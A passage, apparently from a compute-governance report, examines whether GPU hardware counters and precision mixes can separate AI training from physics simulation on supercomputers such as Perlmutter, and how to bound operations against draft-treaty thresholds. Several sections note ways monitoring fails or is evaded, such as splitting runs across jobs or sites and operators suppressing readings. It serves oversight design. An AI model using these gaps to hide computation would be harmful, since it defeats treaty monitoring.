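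Processor utilization would distinguish AI training from physics simulation more easily than numerical precision would. The lattice products are sparse (nearly all entries of the matrix are zero), and they ran at about 8% of the processors' peak rate in both FP64 and FP16. They also ran on ordinary arithmetic units, though that may change, since Fugaku's successor will have NVIDIA GPUs and Kanamori and colleagues name tensor units as a next step.

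### Iterative refinement and HPL-MxP

The two-loop method is a form of iterative refinement, which the mathematician James Wilkinson programmed for an early British computer in the 1940s. Suppose a machine that divides to only two significant digits has to solve 3x = 1. Its first answer is 0.33. The remaining error, calculated accurately, is 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01. Solving 3x = 0.01 gives a correction of 0.0033, which brings the answer to 0.3333. Each pass adds two more correct digits, although each division still produces only two.

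For a dense system of n equations, the modern version has these steps:

1. Factorise A in low precision into a lower triangular matrix L and an upper triangular matrix U. This takes about (2/3)n³ operations.
2. Use L and U to calculate a first, rough solution x.
3. Calculate the remaining error, r = b − Ax, in FP64 from the original matrix. This takes about 2n² operations.
4. Use the same L and U to solve for a correction, and add it to x in FP64. Repeat from step 3 until r is small enough.

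*A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (Abdelfattah, Anzt and colleagues, 2020) emphasises that the factorisation is the only step whose number of operations grows with the cube of n. With k passes, calculating r in FP64 makes up about 3k/n of the arithmetic. For five passes, this is 0.15% when n is 10,000 and less than two millionths when n is 10 million.

Refinement works only if each rough solution is at least partly right. By the condition-number rule, an FP16 solution has no reliable digits once the condition number passes a few thousand. Abdelfattah and colleagues put the practical limit for an FP16 factorisation at a condition number of about 10^4. The GMRES-IR variant uses L and U to speed up a second iterative method, which finds the correction more accurately. This raises the limit to about 10^8, or 10^12 if the program calculates r in 128 bits.

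The supercomputer benchmark HPL-MxP, which El Capitan runs much faster than its FP64 counterpart, uses iterative refinement. It factorises the matrix block by block, handling the small diagonal blocks in FP32 and then updating the rest of the matrix with large FP16 GEMMs on the tensor units, the same operation as in 16-bit training. The FP64 steps come at the end and make up a negligible share of the operations. Training usually does more of its arithmetic above 16 bits, so judging by precision mix alone can make HPL-MxP seem the likelier AI workload of the two.

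The HPL-MxP benchmark uses an artificially easy matrix. Each diagonal entry is larger than all the others in its row combined, which keeps the number of passes small and removes the need to reorder rows. Real problems gain less from mixed precision. Kashi and colleagues report that refinement with an FP16 factorisation on a V100 was four times as fast as FP64 for easy matrices and three times as fast for a difficult one. For sparse matrices, which are far more common in engineering, using tensor units sped up one solver by less than 5%.

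Some real applications consist mostly of dense matrix products. The quantum chemistry program DFT-FE does about 85% of its operations in FP32 and the rest in FP64. The genomics program CoMet compares genetic variants using GEMMs, and on Frontier it sustained 6.71 × 10^18 operations per second in a mix of FP16 and FP32. At that rate it would pass the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 operations in about 25 minutes, so an upper-bound test could not clear it. CoMet is not a physics simulation, but an inspector at a scientific computing centre would still have to deal with it.

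### Five applications on Huawei's AI chips

In *Ascend to Science*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted five scientific applications to Huawei's Ascend 910 series, which was built for AI. These chips have tensor units for FP16 and, in the newer versions, FP32. The programs had to run FP64 calculations on the host processor.

| Application | Main changes | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP | FP16 GEMMs on the chip, FP64 steps on the host | FP64 level after refinement | Grew almost in proportion to the number of chips |
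| Low-rank matrix decomposition | FP32, with a repeated step to remove rounding errors | Stable convergence with a tolerance of 0.005 | About 10 times the GPU baseline for 10,000 rows |
| FP32 matrix multiplication | Each number split into two FP16 parts | Error about 10^−7, against 10^−4 in plain FP16 | About 60 trillion operations per second |
| Quantum circuit simulation | Successive operations merged to reduce memory traffic | Checked against a reference program | 11.4 seconds, against 14.3 on an NVIDIA A800 |
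| Monte Carlo simulation of an alloy | Branching code rewritten as uniform vector operations | Checked against a reference program | Half the rate per chip of an NVIDIA H800 version |

The matrix multiplication is the most relevant to precision counters. Xue and colleagues wrote each FP32 matrix as the sum of a large part and a small remainder, A = A₁ + A₂ and B = B₁ + B₂, with every part in FP16. They then calculated

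AB ≈ A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

and left out A₂B₂ because it is tiny. A counter would record three FP16 products, although the user asked for one FP32 product and got FP32 accuracy. The ordinary units of the same chip can do only about 2 trillion FP32 operations per second, so the detour was well worth it. Emulated FP64 takes the idea further, with more parts.

The tenfold speedup for matrix decomposition is somewhat doubtful because the paper describes the GPU baseline in one place as a similar randomised method and in another as a full decomposition, which takes much more computation. The Monte Carlo result also shows how much work such a move can take, since a straightforward version of its main calculation took 83 seconds and the final version took 0.015 seconds.

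The quantum circuit and Monte Carlo programs depend mainly on data movement and the ordinary vector units, so running them on an AI chip did not make their arithmetic look like that of AI work. HPL-MxP is harder to recognise on Ascend than on a GPU, because all its FP64 work happens on the host and the AI chip's own counters would show none. Xue and colleagues did not test sparse solvers, Fourier transforms or general grid-based codes, which make up much of physics simulation, and they consider these chips poorly suited to sparse work.

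### Typical precision mixes

FP64 remains the default in many fields. Kashi and colleagues surveyed the applications that Oak Ridge prepared for Frontier and found no published mixed-precision version of several, including the astrophysics code Cholla and the turbulence code GESTS. Developers often have little incentive to write one. GESTS, for example, spends about 70% of its time on communication between processors, so faster arithmetic would hardly help. The mixes below, many from the same survey, describe individual programs and methods, so they do not show how common each type is on a working machine. Job records from the Perlmutter supercomputer are a better guide to that.

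| Type of code | Typical precision mix | Mostly dense GEMMs? |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysical gas flow (Cholla) | FP64 | No |
| Aerodynamics (FUN3D) | FP64, with FP32 and FP16 storage in parts of the solver | No |
| Weather forecasting | Mostly FP32, some FP64 | No |
| Ocean and climate models | FP64, or FP32 with selected sums in FP64 | No |
| Molecular dynamics | FP32 forces, with sums in FP64 or 64-bit integers | No |
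| Molecular dynamics with neural networks | FP32 and some FP16 in the networks, FP64 elsewhere | Partly |
| Lattice quantum chromodynamics | FP16 or FP32, with FP64 corrections | No |
| Quantum chemistry (DFT-FE) | About 85% FP32, 15% FP64 | Yes |
| Dense solvers with refinement (HPL-MxP) | Almost all FP16, with a trace of FP64 | Yes |
| Genomic comparison (CoMet) | FP16 inputs with FP32 sums | Yes |

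## What hardware counters record about precision

The precision mixes in the table above come from researchers who could read the programs. An inspector who cannot read them has to estimate the mix from hardware counters. The counters that data centres routinely collect mostly record how long each type of arithmetic unit was busy, not how many operations it performed, and the most widely available tensor reading combines all formats.

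### NVIDIA's monitoring fields

Data centres often collect these readings with NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a program that runs in the background on each machine. For each type of arithmetic unit, or pipe, DCGM reports the pipe activity, which is the fraction of clock cycles in which the unit was busy. NVIDIA's *Profiling* and NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* describe the fields that matter for precision:

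| Field | Units covered | Formats |
|---|---|---|
| 1004 | All tensor units | Any |
| 1006 | Ordinary FP64 units | FP64 |
| 1007 | Ordinary FP32 units | FP32 and some integer work |
| 1008 | Ordinary FP16 units | FP16 |
| 1013 | Tensor units, integer instructions (IMMA) | Mainly INT8 |
| 1014 | Tensor units, half-precision instructions (HMMA) | FP16, BF16 and TF32 |
| 1015 | Tensor units, double-precision instructions (DFMA) | FP64 |

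Field 1008 measures FP16 activity but leaves out the tensor units, where a modern training run does nearly all its 16-bit arithmetic. A large FP16 training run can therefore show almost no activity in this field, and an inspector who relied on it to find AI training would miss the run. In field 1007, which measures FP32 activity, a program that does a lot of integer multiplication may look like an FP32 job.

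Not every chip offers the last three fields. NVIDIA's management library provides the same split of tensor activity, but only on "Hopper or newer" chips (the H100 and its successors), according to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*. The DCGM list does not show which chips support each field, and NVIDIA warns administrators not to assume that a field available on one generation exists on another. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyses a month of readings from Perlmutter's A100s, a chip released two years before the H100, and its data contain only the pooled tensor field.

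NVIDIA's profiling fields do not report FP8 or FP4 activity separately on any chip. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide to a monitoring tool, names an FP8 tensor field and marks it "if available", but NVIDIA's list of fields does not include it. The routine readings are therefore least specific for the formats that developers have been moving to.

Even the existing labels can be confusing. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* lists separate tensor readings for "DFMA" and "DMMA" without explaining the difference. In NVIDIA's instruction set, DMMA is the FP64 matrix instruction and DFMA is the ordinary FP64 multiply-add, but the Kempner Institute labels DFMA as FP64 and DMMA as TF32 or FP32. An inspector should test such labels by running a matrix product in a known format and checking which reading rises. NVIDIA's dcgmproftester program generates test loads for this kind of check.

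### From pipe activity to operations

The usual conversion is

operations per second = pipe activity × peak rate.

Cankur and colleagues used hardware counters to estimate how fast Perlmutter's jobs were computing. The estimate is straightforward for the ordinary units because each counter field corresponds to roughly one number format. An A100's ordinary FP64 units peak at 9.7 trillion operations per second, so 50% activity means about 4.9 trillion.

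The pooled tensor field has no single peak rate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a paper on checking AI computation through electricity use, lists the A100's tensor peaks for the shorter formats. Together with the FP64 peak of 19.5 trillion, they give very different answers for a tensor activity of 10%:

| If the tensor work was in | Peak rate (trillion per second) | Operations at 10% activity (trillion per second) |
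|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 624 | 62 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 312 | 31 |
| TF32 | 156 | 16 |
| FP64 | 19.5 | 2 |

Tensor units can perform 16 times as many operations per second in BF16 as in FP64. Suppose a job shows 50% activity on the ordinary FP64 units and 10% on the tensor units. About 87% of its operations were in low precision if the tensor work was in BF16, but none were if it was in FP64. The same readings therefore fit both a job dominated by AI arithmetic and a pure FP64 simulation.

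The same example shows why shares of busy time are a poor substitute for shares of operations. On an A100, a fully busy cycle of BF16 tensor work contains 32 times as many operations as a fully busy cycle on the ordinary FP64 units. So although the FP64 units in the BF16 case were busy five times as much as the tensor units, they did less than a sixth as many operations. Someone who compared only the two activity readings would wrongly conclude that the job was mainly FP64.

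NVIDIA's manual describes the pooled field as covering half-precision and integer instructions, while the field list defines it as covering any tensor pipe. The narrower description probably dates from before the A100, when NVIDIA's tensor units could not do FP64. If it were still accurate, the factor of 16 would disappear, but the field would not include FP64 tensor work at all.

Hopper and later chips give FP64 its own reading, which removes most of the ambiguity, but some remains among the short formats. On an H100, the FP8 peak is twice the FP16 peak, and on a GB200, FP4 runs at four times the BF16 rate. These differences can change the result of an upper-bound test. Sixteen H100s with their tensor units 60% busy for a week would perform about 5.7 × 10^21 operations in FP16, below the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22, but about 1.1 × 10^22 in FP8, above it. An inspector who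 cannot tell the formats apart has to assume the fastest one the chip supports. The resulting bound is valid, but two to four times too high for a job that ran in 16 bits.

### Clock speed

A chip's peak rate is calculated at a particular clock speed. An A100 has 108 multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. Each can do 2,048 FP16 tensor operations per cycle, so at 1.41 billion cycles per second the chip can do 312 trillion operations per second. When the chip slows down to save power or avoid overheating, this calculation gives too high a figure.

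In an NVIDIA example, a test program kept an A100's tensor units about 93% busy with FP16 matrix products, which should correspond to 290 trillion operations per second at the chip's full clock speed. The program measured 253 trillion. A lower clock speed of about 1.23 billion cycles per second would account for the gap.

Idle time causes a larger error. DCGM divides busy cycles by elapsed cycles, and an idle chip runs its clock slowly, so an idle second contains fewer cycles than a busy one. Suppose an H100 works at 1,980 MHz for half an interval and idles at 345 MHz for the other half. About 85% of the cycles fall in the busy half, so a unit that was fully busy during that half has an activity of 85%. Multiplying that figure by the peak rate overstates the operations by a factor of about 1.7, because the unit was busy for only half the time.

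*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the H100s of a university supercomputer in Aachen, multiprocessors sometimes appeared busier than the GPU containing them, which should be impossible. On a quantum chemistry program and several benchmarks, the raw figures for multiprocessor activity differed from those of Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's detailed profiler, by 28 percentage points on average. Correcting for clock speed and for periods when no program was running on the GPU reduced the difference to about 2 points. The paper notes that tensor activity also seems to depend on clock speed, but does not report the same comparison for it.

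Running totals of busy cycles avoid the problem, because

operations = busy cycles × operations per cycle,

and the number of operations per cycle does not depend on the clock. In January 2026, Wassermann and colleagues regretted that programs could not read the raw totals. NVIDIA now documents them, with separate counts since the last reboot for FP64, FP32, FP16, integer and several kinds of tensor work. An inspector could read the totals at the start and end of a month and subtract. This suits the upper-bound test particularly well, since a total includes work done between readings, but a reboot in the middle of the month would reset the count.

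### Counting operations by format

A chip can also count instructions or operations directly. Instruction counts need care because instructions differ greatly in how much arithmetic they perform. A common FP16 tensor instruction multiplies a 16 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 8 matrix, which takes 2,048 multiplications and as many additions. An ordinary multiply-add instruction on an NVIDIA GPU handles 32 pairs of numbers, for 64 operations. One tensor instruction therefore does as much arithmetic as 64 ordinary ones, so an instruction count would greatly understate the low-precision share of the arithmetic.

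Recent versions of Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler, count operations by number format. In *Tensor Core Flops*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user could not find these counts in one version of the profiler, and the reply showed that a later version has them. One of the counts covers tensor operations with BF16 inputs and FP32 results, on a chip from the same generation as the A100. This suggests that routine monitoring combines the formats into one reading more because of limits in its fields than because of limits in the chip.

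AMD's chips matter here because they power Frontier and El Capitan. AMD's profiling tools count instructions separately for each format. For the MI200 series, which Frontier uses, the FP64 formula is

FP64 operations = 64 × (A + M + S + 2F) + 512 × X.

A, M and S are the numbers of FP64 additions, multiplications and special functions such as square roots. F is the number of multiply-add instructions, which count double because each does two operations per element. The factor of 64 is there because one instruction processes 64 numbers at once. X counts the matrix units' operations in blocks of 512. Similar formulas apply to FP32 and FP16, and the matrix units also have counts for BF16 and INT8.

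Suppose the counters for a job show 10^12 FP64 multiply-add instructions, an FP64 matrix count of 10^12 and a BF16 matrix count of 10^13. The job has done 6.4 × 10^14 operations in FP64 and 5.1 × 10^15 in BF16, so about 89% of its arithmetic was in low precision. This calculation doesn't require a peak rate or clock speed, and FP64 matrix work can't be mistaken for BF16 because the counters record the two separately.

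The factor of 64 is accurate only if every instruction uses all 64 positions. In code with many branches, some positions sit idle, so the formula counts operations that never happened. This error is harmless for an upper-bound test because it can only make the total too high.

These counts come from a profiler, which is a practical drawback. The chip cannot record them all at once, so collecting the full set takes several runs of the program. Routine monitoring provides less information. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* for cluster monitoring marks "GPU_MMA_ACTIVITY", its metric for the matrix units, as deprecated and unsupported on every platform.

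Ordinary processors (CPUs) have had similar counters for years. Intel's server chips count FP32 and FP64 instructions separately for each vector width, the number of bits an instruction processes at once. A 512-bit instruction handles eight FP64 numbers or sixteen FP32 numbers, so multiplying the instruction count by eight or sixteen gives the number of operations. These counters would help with simulations that run partly on the host processor, such as the HPL-MxP version for Huawei's chips.

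### Sampling intervals and gaps

DCGM takes a reading every second by default and can take one as often as every 100 milliseconds. Perlmutter's administrators set the interval to 10 seconds, and users cannot change it, according to Cankur and colleagues. Each activity reading is an average over an interval. An H200 could complete a hundred large FP16 matrix products in 100 milliseconds, so none of these settings shows individual operations. This hardly matters for estimating a job's precision mix, because the averages still add up to the right total.

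Some GPUs cannot record every field at once. On NVIDIA's T4, an older chip, tensor and FP32 activity share one group, while FP64 and FP16 each have their own. DCGM therefore switches between the groups and estimates each reading from the part of the time it was sampled. These estimates should be fairly good over a long job. But NVIDIA notes that fast sampling while switching produces zeros, which a careless analyst could mistake for a job with no FP64 work.

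DCGM also needs the same hardware counters as the profilers that programmers use to speed up their code, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's collection while someone uses Nsight Compute or a similar tool. During a pause, the fields return blanks for every GPU on that machine. Users therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for monitoring to stop. A total with blanks in it is no longer an upper bound, so an inspector would have to assume that the chips ran at full speed in the fastest format throughout each gap. Wassermann and colleagues saw no such conflict when they used the management library on H100s, so this problem may be avoidable on newer chips.

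Anyone using the readings also has to match them to jobs. On Perlmutter, the readings include a time, a machine and a GPU number but no job number, so Cankur and colleagues had to combine them with the scheduler's record of which job had which machine. When several customers share one GPU, DCGM can report each partition separately. In an example from NVIDIA's manual, two partitions each have a tensor activity of about 95%, but the figure for the whole chip is 82% because part of it belongs to neither partition.

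### Access rights and confidential computing

Ordinary users cannot read the counters unless an administrator grants access, a restriction that NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* attributes to security. This is no obstacle for a computing centre that monitors its own machines, but an outside inspector would depend on the operator to collect the data. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the readings.

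Counter readings may be unavailable under confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that keep a customer's code and data secret even from the company that runs the machine. On the H100, turning it on disables all performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. NVIDIA provides a separate mode for developers who need to profile their code.

The main attraction of this method is that it protects secrets, but the customers who most want to keep their code from an inspector are also likely to want confidential computing, and an H100 cannot provide a precision reading while that protection is on. A monitoring scheme could require customers to leave it off, but they would then have to trust the operator with their data. The operator can tell when the protection is on, because NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* includes a field that reports it. An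 inspector could then record the type of such a job as unknown and check it some other way.

### The cost of finer data

DCGM slows jobs very little, so centres can leave it running. Detailed profiling slows them far more. WAVE, a 2026 method for overseeing AI models without seeing their contents, uses Nsight Compute to read 24 counters for every kernel (a single routine that runs on the GPU). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for this profiling, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. Much of the delay arises because the profiler cannot read all its counters in one pass, so it runs each kernel several times and restores the contents of memory between runs.

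WAVE identified families of AI models during inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, which is a finer distinction than telling AI training from physics simulation. An inspector checking only number formats would need fewer counters and probably fewer passes, but the overhead still rules out continuous use on a large machine.

Spot checks would add much less overhead. Profiling ten seconds' worth of a week-long job at the highest reported overhead would take about nine minutes, or less than 0.1% of the week. On an A100, the sample could show whether the tensor work was in BF16 or FP64, and the routine readings could then supply the total. But Nsight Compute can only attach to a program that someone started under it, so the operator would have to plan the check before the job began. The customer could also notice the slowdown, and a job that alternated between simulation and training might be simulating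 during the sample.

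## A precision rule tested on a working supercomputer

Perlmutter is a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It has 1,792 GPU nodes, each a separate computer with four A100 chips, for a total of 7,168 GPUs. Perlmutter is a good place to test a precision rule because scientists run hundreds of programs on it, including physics simulations and AI, and its staff keep the pipe activity readings for every job.

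Cankur and colleagues analysed the readings from 1 March to 1 April 2025 to learn how efficiently jobs used the chips, not to detect AI. But they also sorted the jobs by the arithmetic units each job used, which is the information a simple precision rule needs.

### How the study sorted the jobs

Monitoring software recorded every GPU's activity every 10 seconds. Cankur and colleagues averaged each job's readings over time and then over all its GPUs. Each job then had four means, one each for the ordinary FP16, FP32 and FP64 units and one for the tensor units, whose reading combines all formats. They counted a type of unit as used if its mean exceeded 0.5% or the 5th percentile of all jobs' means for that type, whichever was higher.

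Averaging over GPUs makes the threshold harder to reach for some jobs. Perlmutter assigns whole nodes, so a user who needs one GPU gets four, and 12% of the four-GPU jobs used only one. In such a job, the working GPU has to keep a unit busy more than 2% of the time to bring the job's mean above 0.5%.

A threshold of 0.5% is still low enough to catch a large training run. On an A100, tensor activity of 0.5% in BF16 amounts to about 1.6 trillion operations per second. Perlmutter's queue limits jobs to 48 hours, so a job that used every GPU for the full time could do about 2 × 10^21 operations without passing the threshold. The draft treaty on superintelligence requires approval at five times that number.

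The team dropped jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs whose GPUs were almost idle, and jobs from staff accounts, which are often maintenance or testing. That left 75,703 jobs. An inspector could also safely ignore the very short jobs, since the whole machine can do only about 4 × 10^20 BF16 operations in three minutes. Ignoring staff accounts would be a mistake, because a centre could use one to hide a training run.

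### Two simple rules

The table applies two possible rules to the study's groups. GPU utilization is the share of time a GPU was running any program.

| Units used | Jobs | Share | Mean GPU utilization | "Any tensor activity means AI" | "Tensor without FP64 means AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 only | 33,675 | 44% | 36% | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Tensor and FP64 | 13,721 | 18% | 50% | Flagged | Not flagged |
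| FP32 only | 4,485 | 6% | 34% | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Tensor only | 4,463 | 6% | 20% | Flagged | Flagged |
| Tensor and FP32 | 2,694 | 4% | 46% | Flagged | Flagged |
| Anything else | 16,665 | 22% | | Some may be flagged | At most 178 flagged |

The "any tensor activity" rule flags at least 20,878 jobs, or 28%. Some of the jobs in the last row may also have used tensor units, so the share could be as high as 50%.

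The "tensor without FP64" rule assumes that ordinary AI training does not need FP64. It flags at least 7,157 jobs, or 9%. A job in the last row could meet this rule only if it also used the ordinary FP16 units, and only 178 jobs used those, so the rule flags at most 7,335 jobs.

The data do not show which jobs were AI and which were physics, so nobody can calculate either rule's error rate from them. If the 13,721 jobs that used both tensor and FP64 units were all simulations, about two-thirds of the looser rule's 20,878 flags were false alarms. If they were all AI, the stricter rule missed nearly twice as many jobs as it caught.

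NERSC could probably label many of the jobs, because its scheduler records the name of the program each one ran. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) used these names to identify jobs from the same month that ran VASP, a quantum-mechanical simulation program. Matching the names to the pipe readings would show how often each rule flags known physics programs. Outsiders can't do this, because the readings come from a US Department of Energy site and Cankur and colleagues cannot release them.

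There is a much smaller test with labels. Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, collected the same kinds of readings from NERSC's benchmark programs, each running on one node:

| Program | Purpose | Units used | "Any tensor" | "Tensor without FP64" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILC generation | Lattice quantum chromodynamics | FP32, FP64, tensor | Wrong | Right |
| MILC spectrum | Lattice quantum chromodynamics | FP32, FP64, tensor | Wrong | Right |
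| BerkeleyGW Epsilon | Electrons in materials | FP64, tensor | Wrong | Right |
| BerkeleyGW Sigma | Electrons in materials | FP64 | Right | Right |
| LAMMPS | Molecular dynamics | FP32, FP64 | Right | Right |
| DeepCAM | Training a network to recognise weather patterns | FP16, FP32, tensor | Right | Right |

A rule that flags any tensor activity as AI misclassifies three of the five physics programs, while the stricter rule classifies all six programs correctly. That is encouraging, but the sample contains only one AI program, and nobody had tried to disguise it.

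The jobs that the stricter rule flags on Perlmutter are not obviously serious training runs either. Cankur and colleagues warn that some jobs fall in the tensor-only group because their other activity was just below the threshold. The tensor-only jobs kept their GPUs busy only 20% of the time and spread the work very unevenly. About a quarter of them scored at least 0.75 on the study's imbalance scale, the score for a job that does all its work on one of its four GPUs. A developer training a large model would be unlikely to leave three-quarters of the GPUs idle, so many of these jobs may be small experiments.

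The tensor-and-FP32 jobs look more like training. They had the steadiest activity over time of any group, and training needs FP32 for the optimizer and normalization. But there were only 2,694 of them, and the FP32 reading also includes some integer work.

### What the jobs with both tensor and FP64 activity may be

Many of them are probably simulations that multiply FP64 matrices on the tensor units. NERSC's *Transitioning Applications to Perlmutter* points this feature out to users, and BerkeleyGW Epsilon uses it to invert matrices.

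VASP may account for a large part of the tensor-and-FP64 group. It relies heavily on linear algebra libraries and made up at least 20.2% of all GPU jobs submitted to Perlmutter that month. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* covers 32,322 VASP jobs, more than twice the number of jobs in that group. The comparison is rough because the two studies filtered their data differently and the VASP jobs were small, averaging about ten minutes of one node's time.

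Austin and colleagues also concluded that most tensor work on Perlmutter was in FP64. They had analysed an earlier month, July 2024, with more than 135,000 jobs. To convert tensor activity into operations they used the FP64 peak rate, which gave these shares:

| Units | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | 35.9% |
| Ordinary FP64 | 33.4% |
| Tensor, assumed to be FP64 | 30.2% |
| Ordinary FP16 | 0.5% |

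On these figures, FP64 made up about two-thirds of the machine's arithmetic. The main argument for the assumption was that the ordinary FP16 units did too little work to match so much tensor activity. This argument is weaker for AI jobs than for simulations, because a 16-bit training run can leave those units almost idle. Austin and colleagues acknowledged that this check could have missed some reduced-precision tensor work, but they thought such work was unlikely to be widespread.

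The estimate is very sensitive to this assumption because the A100's tensor cores run 16 times as fast in 16-bit formats as in FP64. If only a tenth of the tensor activity had been in 16-bit formats, those formats would have made up about a third of all operations on the machine. If all of it had been, they would have made up 87%. NERSC's physics workload makes the second case very unlikely, but the readings alone do not rule it out.

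Some jobs in the group may be AI. MACE, a machine-learned interatomic potential, trains in FP64 by default, so its matrix products could use the tensor units in FP64. A single job can also run a simulation and then train a network on the results. Because the study gives each job one average per unit, such a job would show both tensor and FP64 activity, just like BerkeleyGW Epsilon.

Other jobs may be simulations that use the tensor units in low precision. *Breaking the Exascale Barrier for the Electronic Structure Problem* (2022) describes one that ran on 1,100 of Perlmutter's nodes, simulating the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus in water. According to Berkeley Lab, the simulation used lower precision for some operations and reached 10^18 operations per second. The "any tensor activity" rule would flag this job, and so would the stricter rule, unless the rest of the program kept the FP64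 units busy enough to pass the threshold. Better counters would not solve this problem, because the job really was doing a large amount of 16-bit matrix multiplication.

### Training limits in current proposals

An inspector who only cares about large training runs does not have to guess what every job is for. Depending on where the limit is, it may be enough to show that a job was too small to matter.

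*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development. Four set numerical limits: the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The strictest are in the draft treaty, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt superintelligence development. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps these limits unchanged.

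An A100 peaks at 312 trillion BF16 operations per second, so Perlmutter's 7,168 A100s together peak at about 2.2 × 10^18. NERSC lists the whole machine's TF32 peak as 1.117 × 10^18, which is half that, as expected.

| Operations | What happens at this level | Time for all of Perlmutter at full BF16 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty requires approval and monitoring | 75 minutes |
| 10^23 | Draft treaty bans further training of an existing model | 12 hours |
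| 10^24 | Draft treaty bans all training | 5 days |
| 10^25 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* bans training; *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* require a licence | 52 days |
| 10^26 | A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required a report | 1.4 years |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* ban training | 14 years |

In a year at full BF16 speed, Perlmutter could do about 7 × 10^25 operations, too few to train a model above the US order's 10^26 threshold. An inspector could work this out without any counters. INT8 is a possible exception because it runs twice as fast on an A100, which would bring the total to 1.4 × 10^26. But INT8 training is still mainly a research method, and no real training run keeps its chips at peak speed for a year.

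The draft treaty's limits are much harder to apply to a machine like this. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. The treaty's drafters also expect better algorithms to make a run of any given size more capable over time, so they chose limits below the size of some existing models. They wanted to avoid interfering with computing unrelated to AI, and considered 10^22 operations high enough that hobbyists and ordinary users would not pass it by accident. Scientists with a supercomputer could easily pass it. At 10^18 operations per second, the spike protein simulation would have done so in less than three hours.

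### The upper-bound test

The test adds up a job's low-precision operations and clears the job if the total is below the limit, whatever else the job computed. On an A100, the calculation is

low-precision operations ≤ GPUs × seconds × (tensor activity × 312 trillion + FP16 activity × 78 trillion),

where 78 trillion is the peak rate of the ordinary FP16 units. To allow for INT8, replace 312 with 624.

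Most jobs on Perlmutter can be cleared without counter readings because they are too small to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. About 85% of the jobs in the study, or 64,183, used a single node. A node's four GPUs running at full BF16 speed for the 48-hour maximum can do 2.2 × 10^20 operations, about a fiftieth of that level. The total would still be far below it if every type of unit on the chip ran at full speed, with the tensor units in INT8.

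Someone could split a training run into many small jobs, saving the model at the end of each and loading it again in the next, so the totals also have to be added up by user or project. The study's 64,183 single-node jobs lasted about 55 minutes on average, so at full BF16 speed they could have done at most 2.6 × 10^23 operations in total. The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10^24 operations, so these jobs could not have contained a banned run even if they had all belonged to one person, but they could have contained a smaller run that needed approval.

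The counters become useful for larger jobs. A job that uses 512 GPUs for 24 hours could do 1.4 × 10^22 operations at full BF16 speed, so its size and duration alone do not clear it. If the counters show 5% tensor activity and no FP16 activity, the total is at most 7 × 10^20 operations, and the job passes easily.

Some simulations will fail the test because the A100's tensor reading does not separate formats. Suppose a simulation keeps the tensor units of 1,000 GPUs 50% busy for a day, entirely in FP64. The formula has to count this work as BF16 and gives 1.3 × 10^22 operations, above the approval level, although the job did no low-precision arithmetic. This error creates extra work for the inspector but does not let a training run through. The separate FP64 tensor reading on the H100 and later chips removes it, at least until simulations start to emulate FP64 with low-precision operations.

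Missing data cause the more dangerous error, an undercount. When Austin and colleagues ran steady test programs on Perlmutter, about 15% of the samples showed exactly zero for every arithmetic unit. They could not find the cause and excluded these samples from their analysis. An inspector who counted these samples as idle time would make the total about 15% too low. A job that appeared to have done 9 × 10^21 operations could have done 1.06 × 10^22 and needed approval.

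The total also has to include slower formats such as TF32 and FP32, and the draft treaty's counting method suggests how to weight them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines the size of a training run as its number of operations or the equivalent number in FP16, whichever is higher. The draft doesn't define "equivalent", but it measures chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits. By that measure, an FP32 operation counts as two FP16 operations and an FP64 operation as four. If TF32 counts as a 32-bit format, training in it on an A100 uses up the limit as quickly as training in BF16, even though it runs at half the speed. With these weights, an A100's ordinary FP32 or FP64 units at full speed add about an eighth as much to the total as its tensor units at full speed in BF16.

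A total from one site also leaves out any part of a training run done elsewhere. A developer could do 6 × 10^21 operations on Perlmutter, move the half-trained model to another centre and do 6 × 10^21 more there, staying below 10^22 at both. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how fast a customer can compute as well as the total. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* include limits on speed, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten their licensing regimes start at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second. Perlmutter's peak BF16 speed is above both thresholds.

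### Why a total is stronger than a ratio

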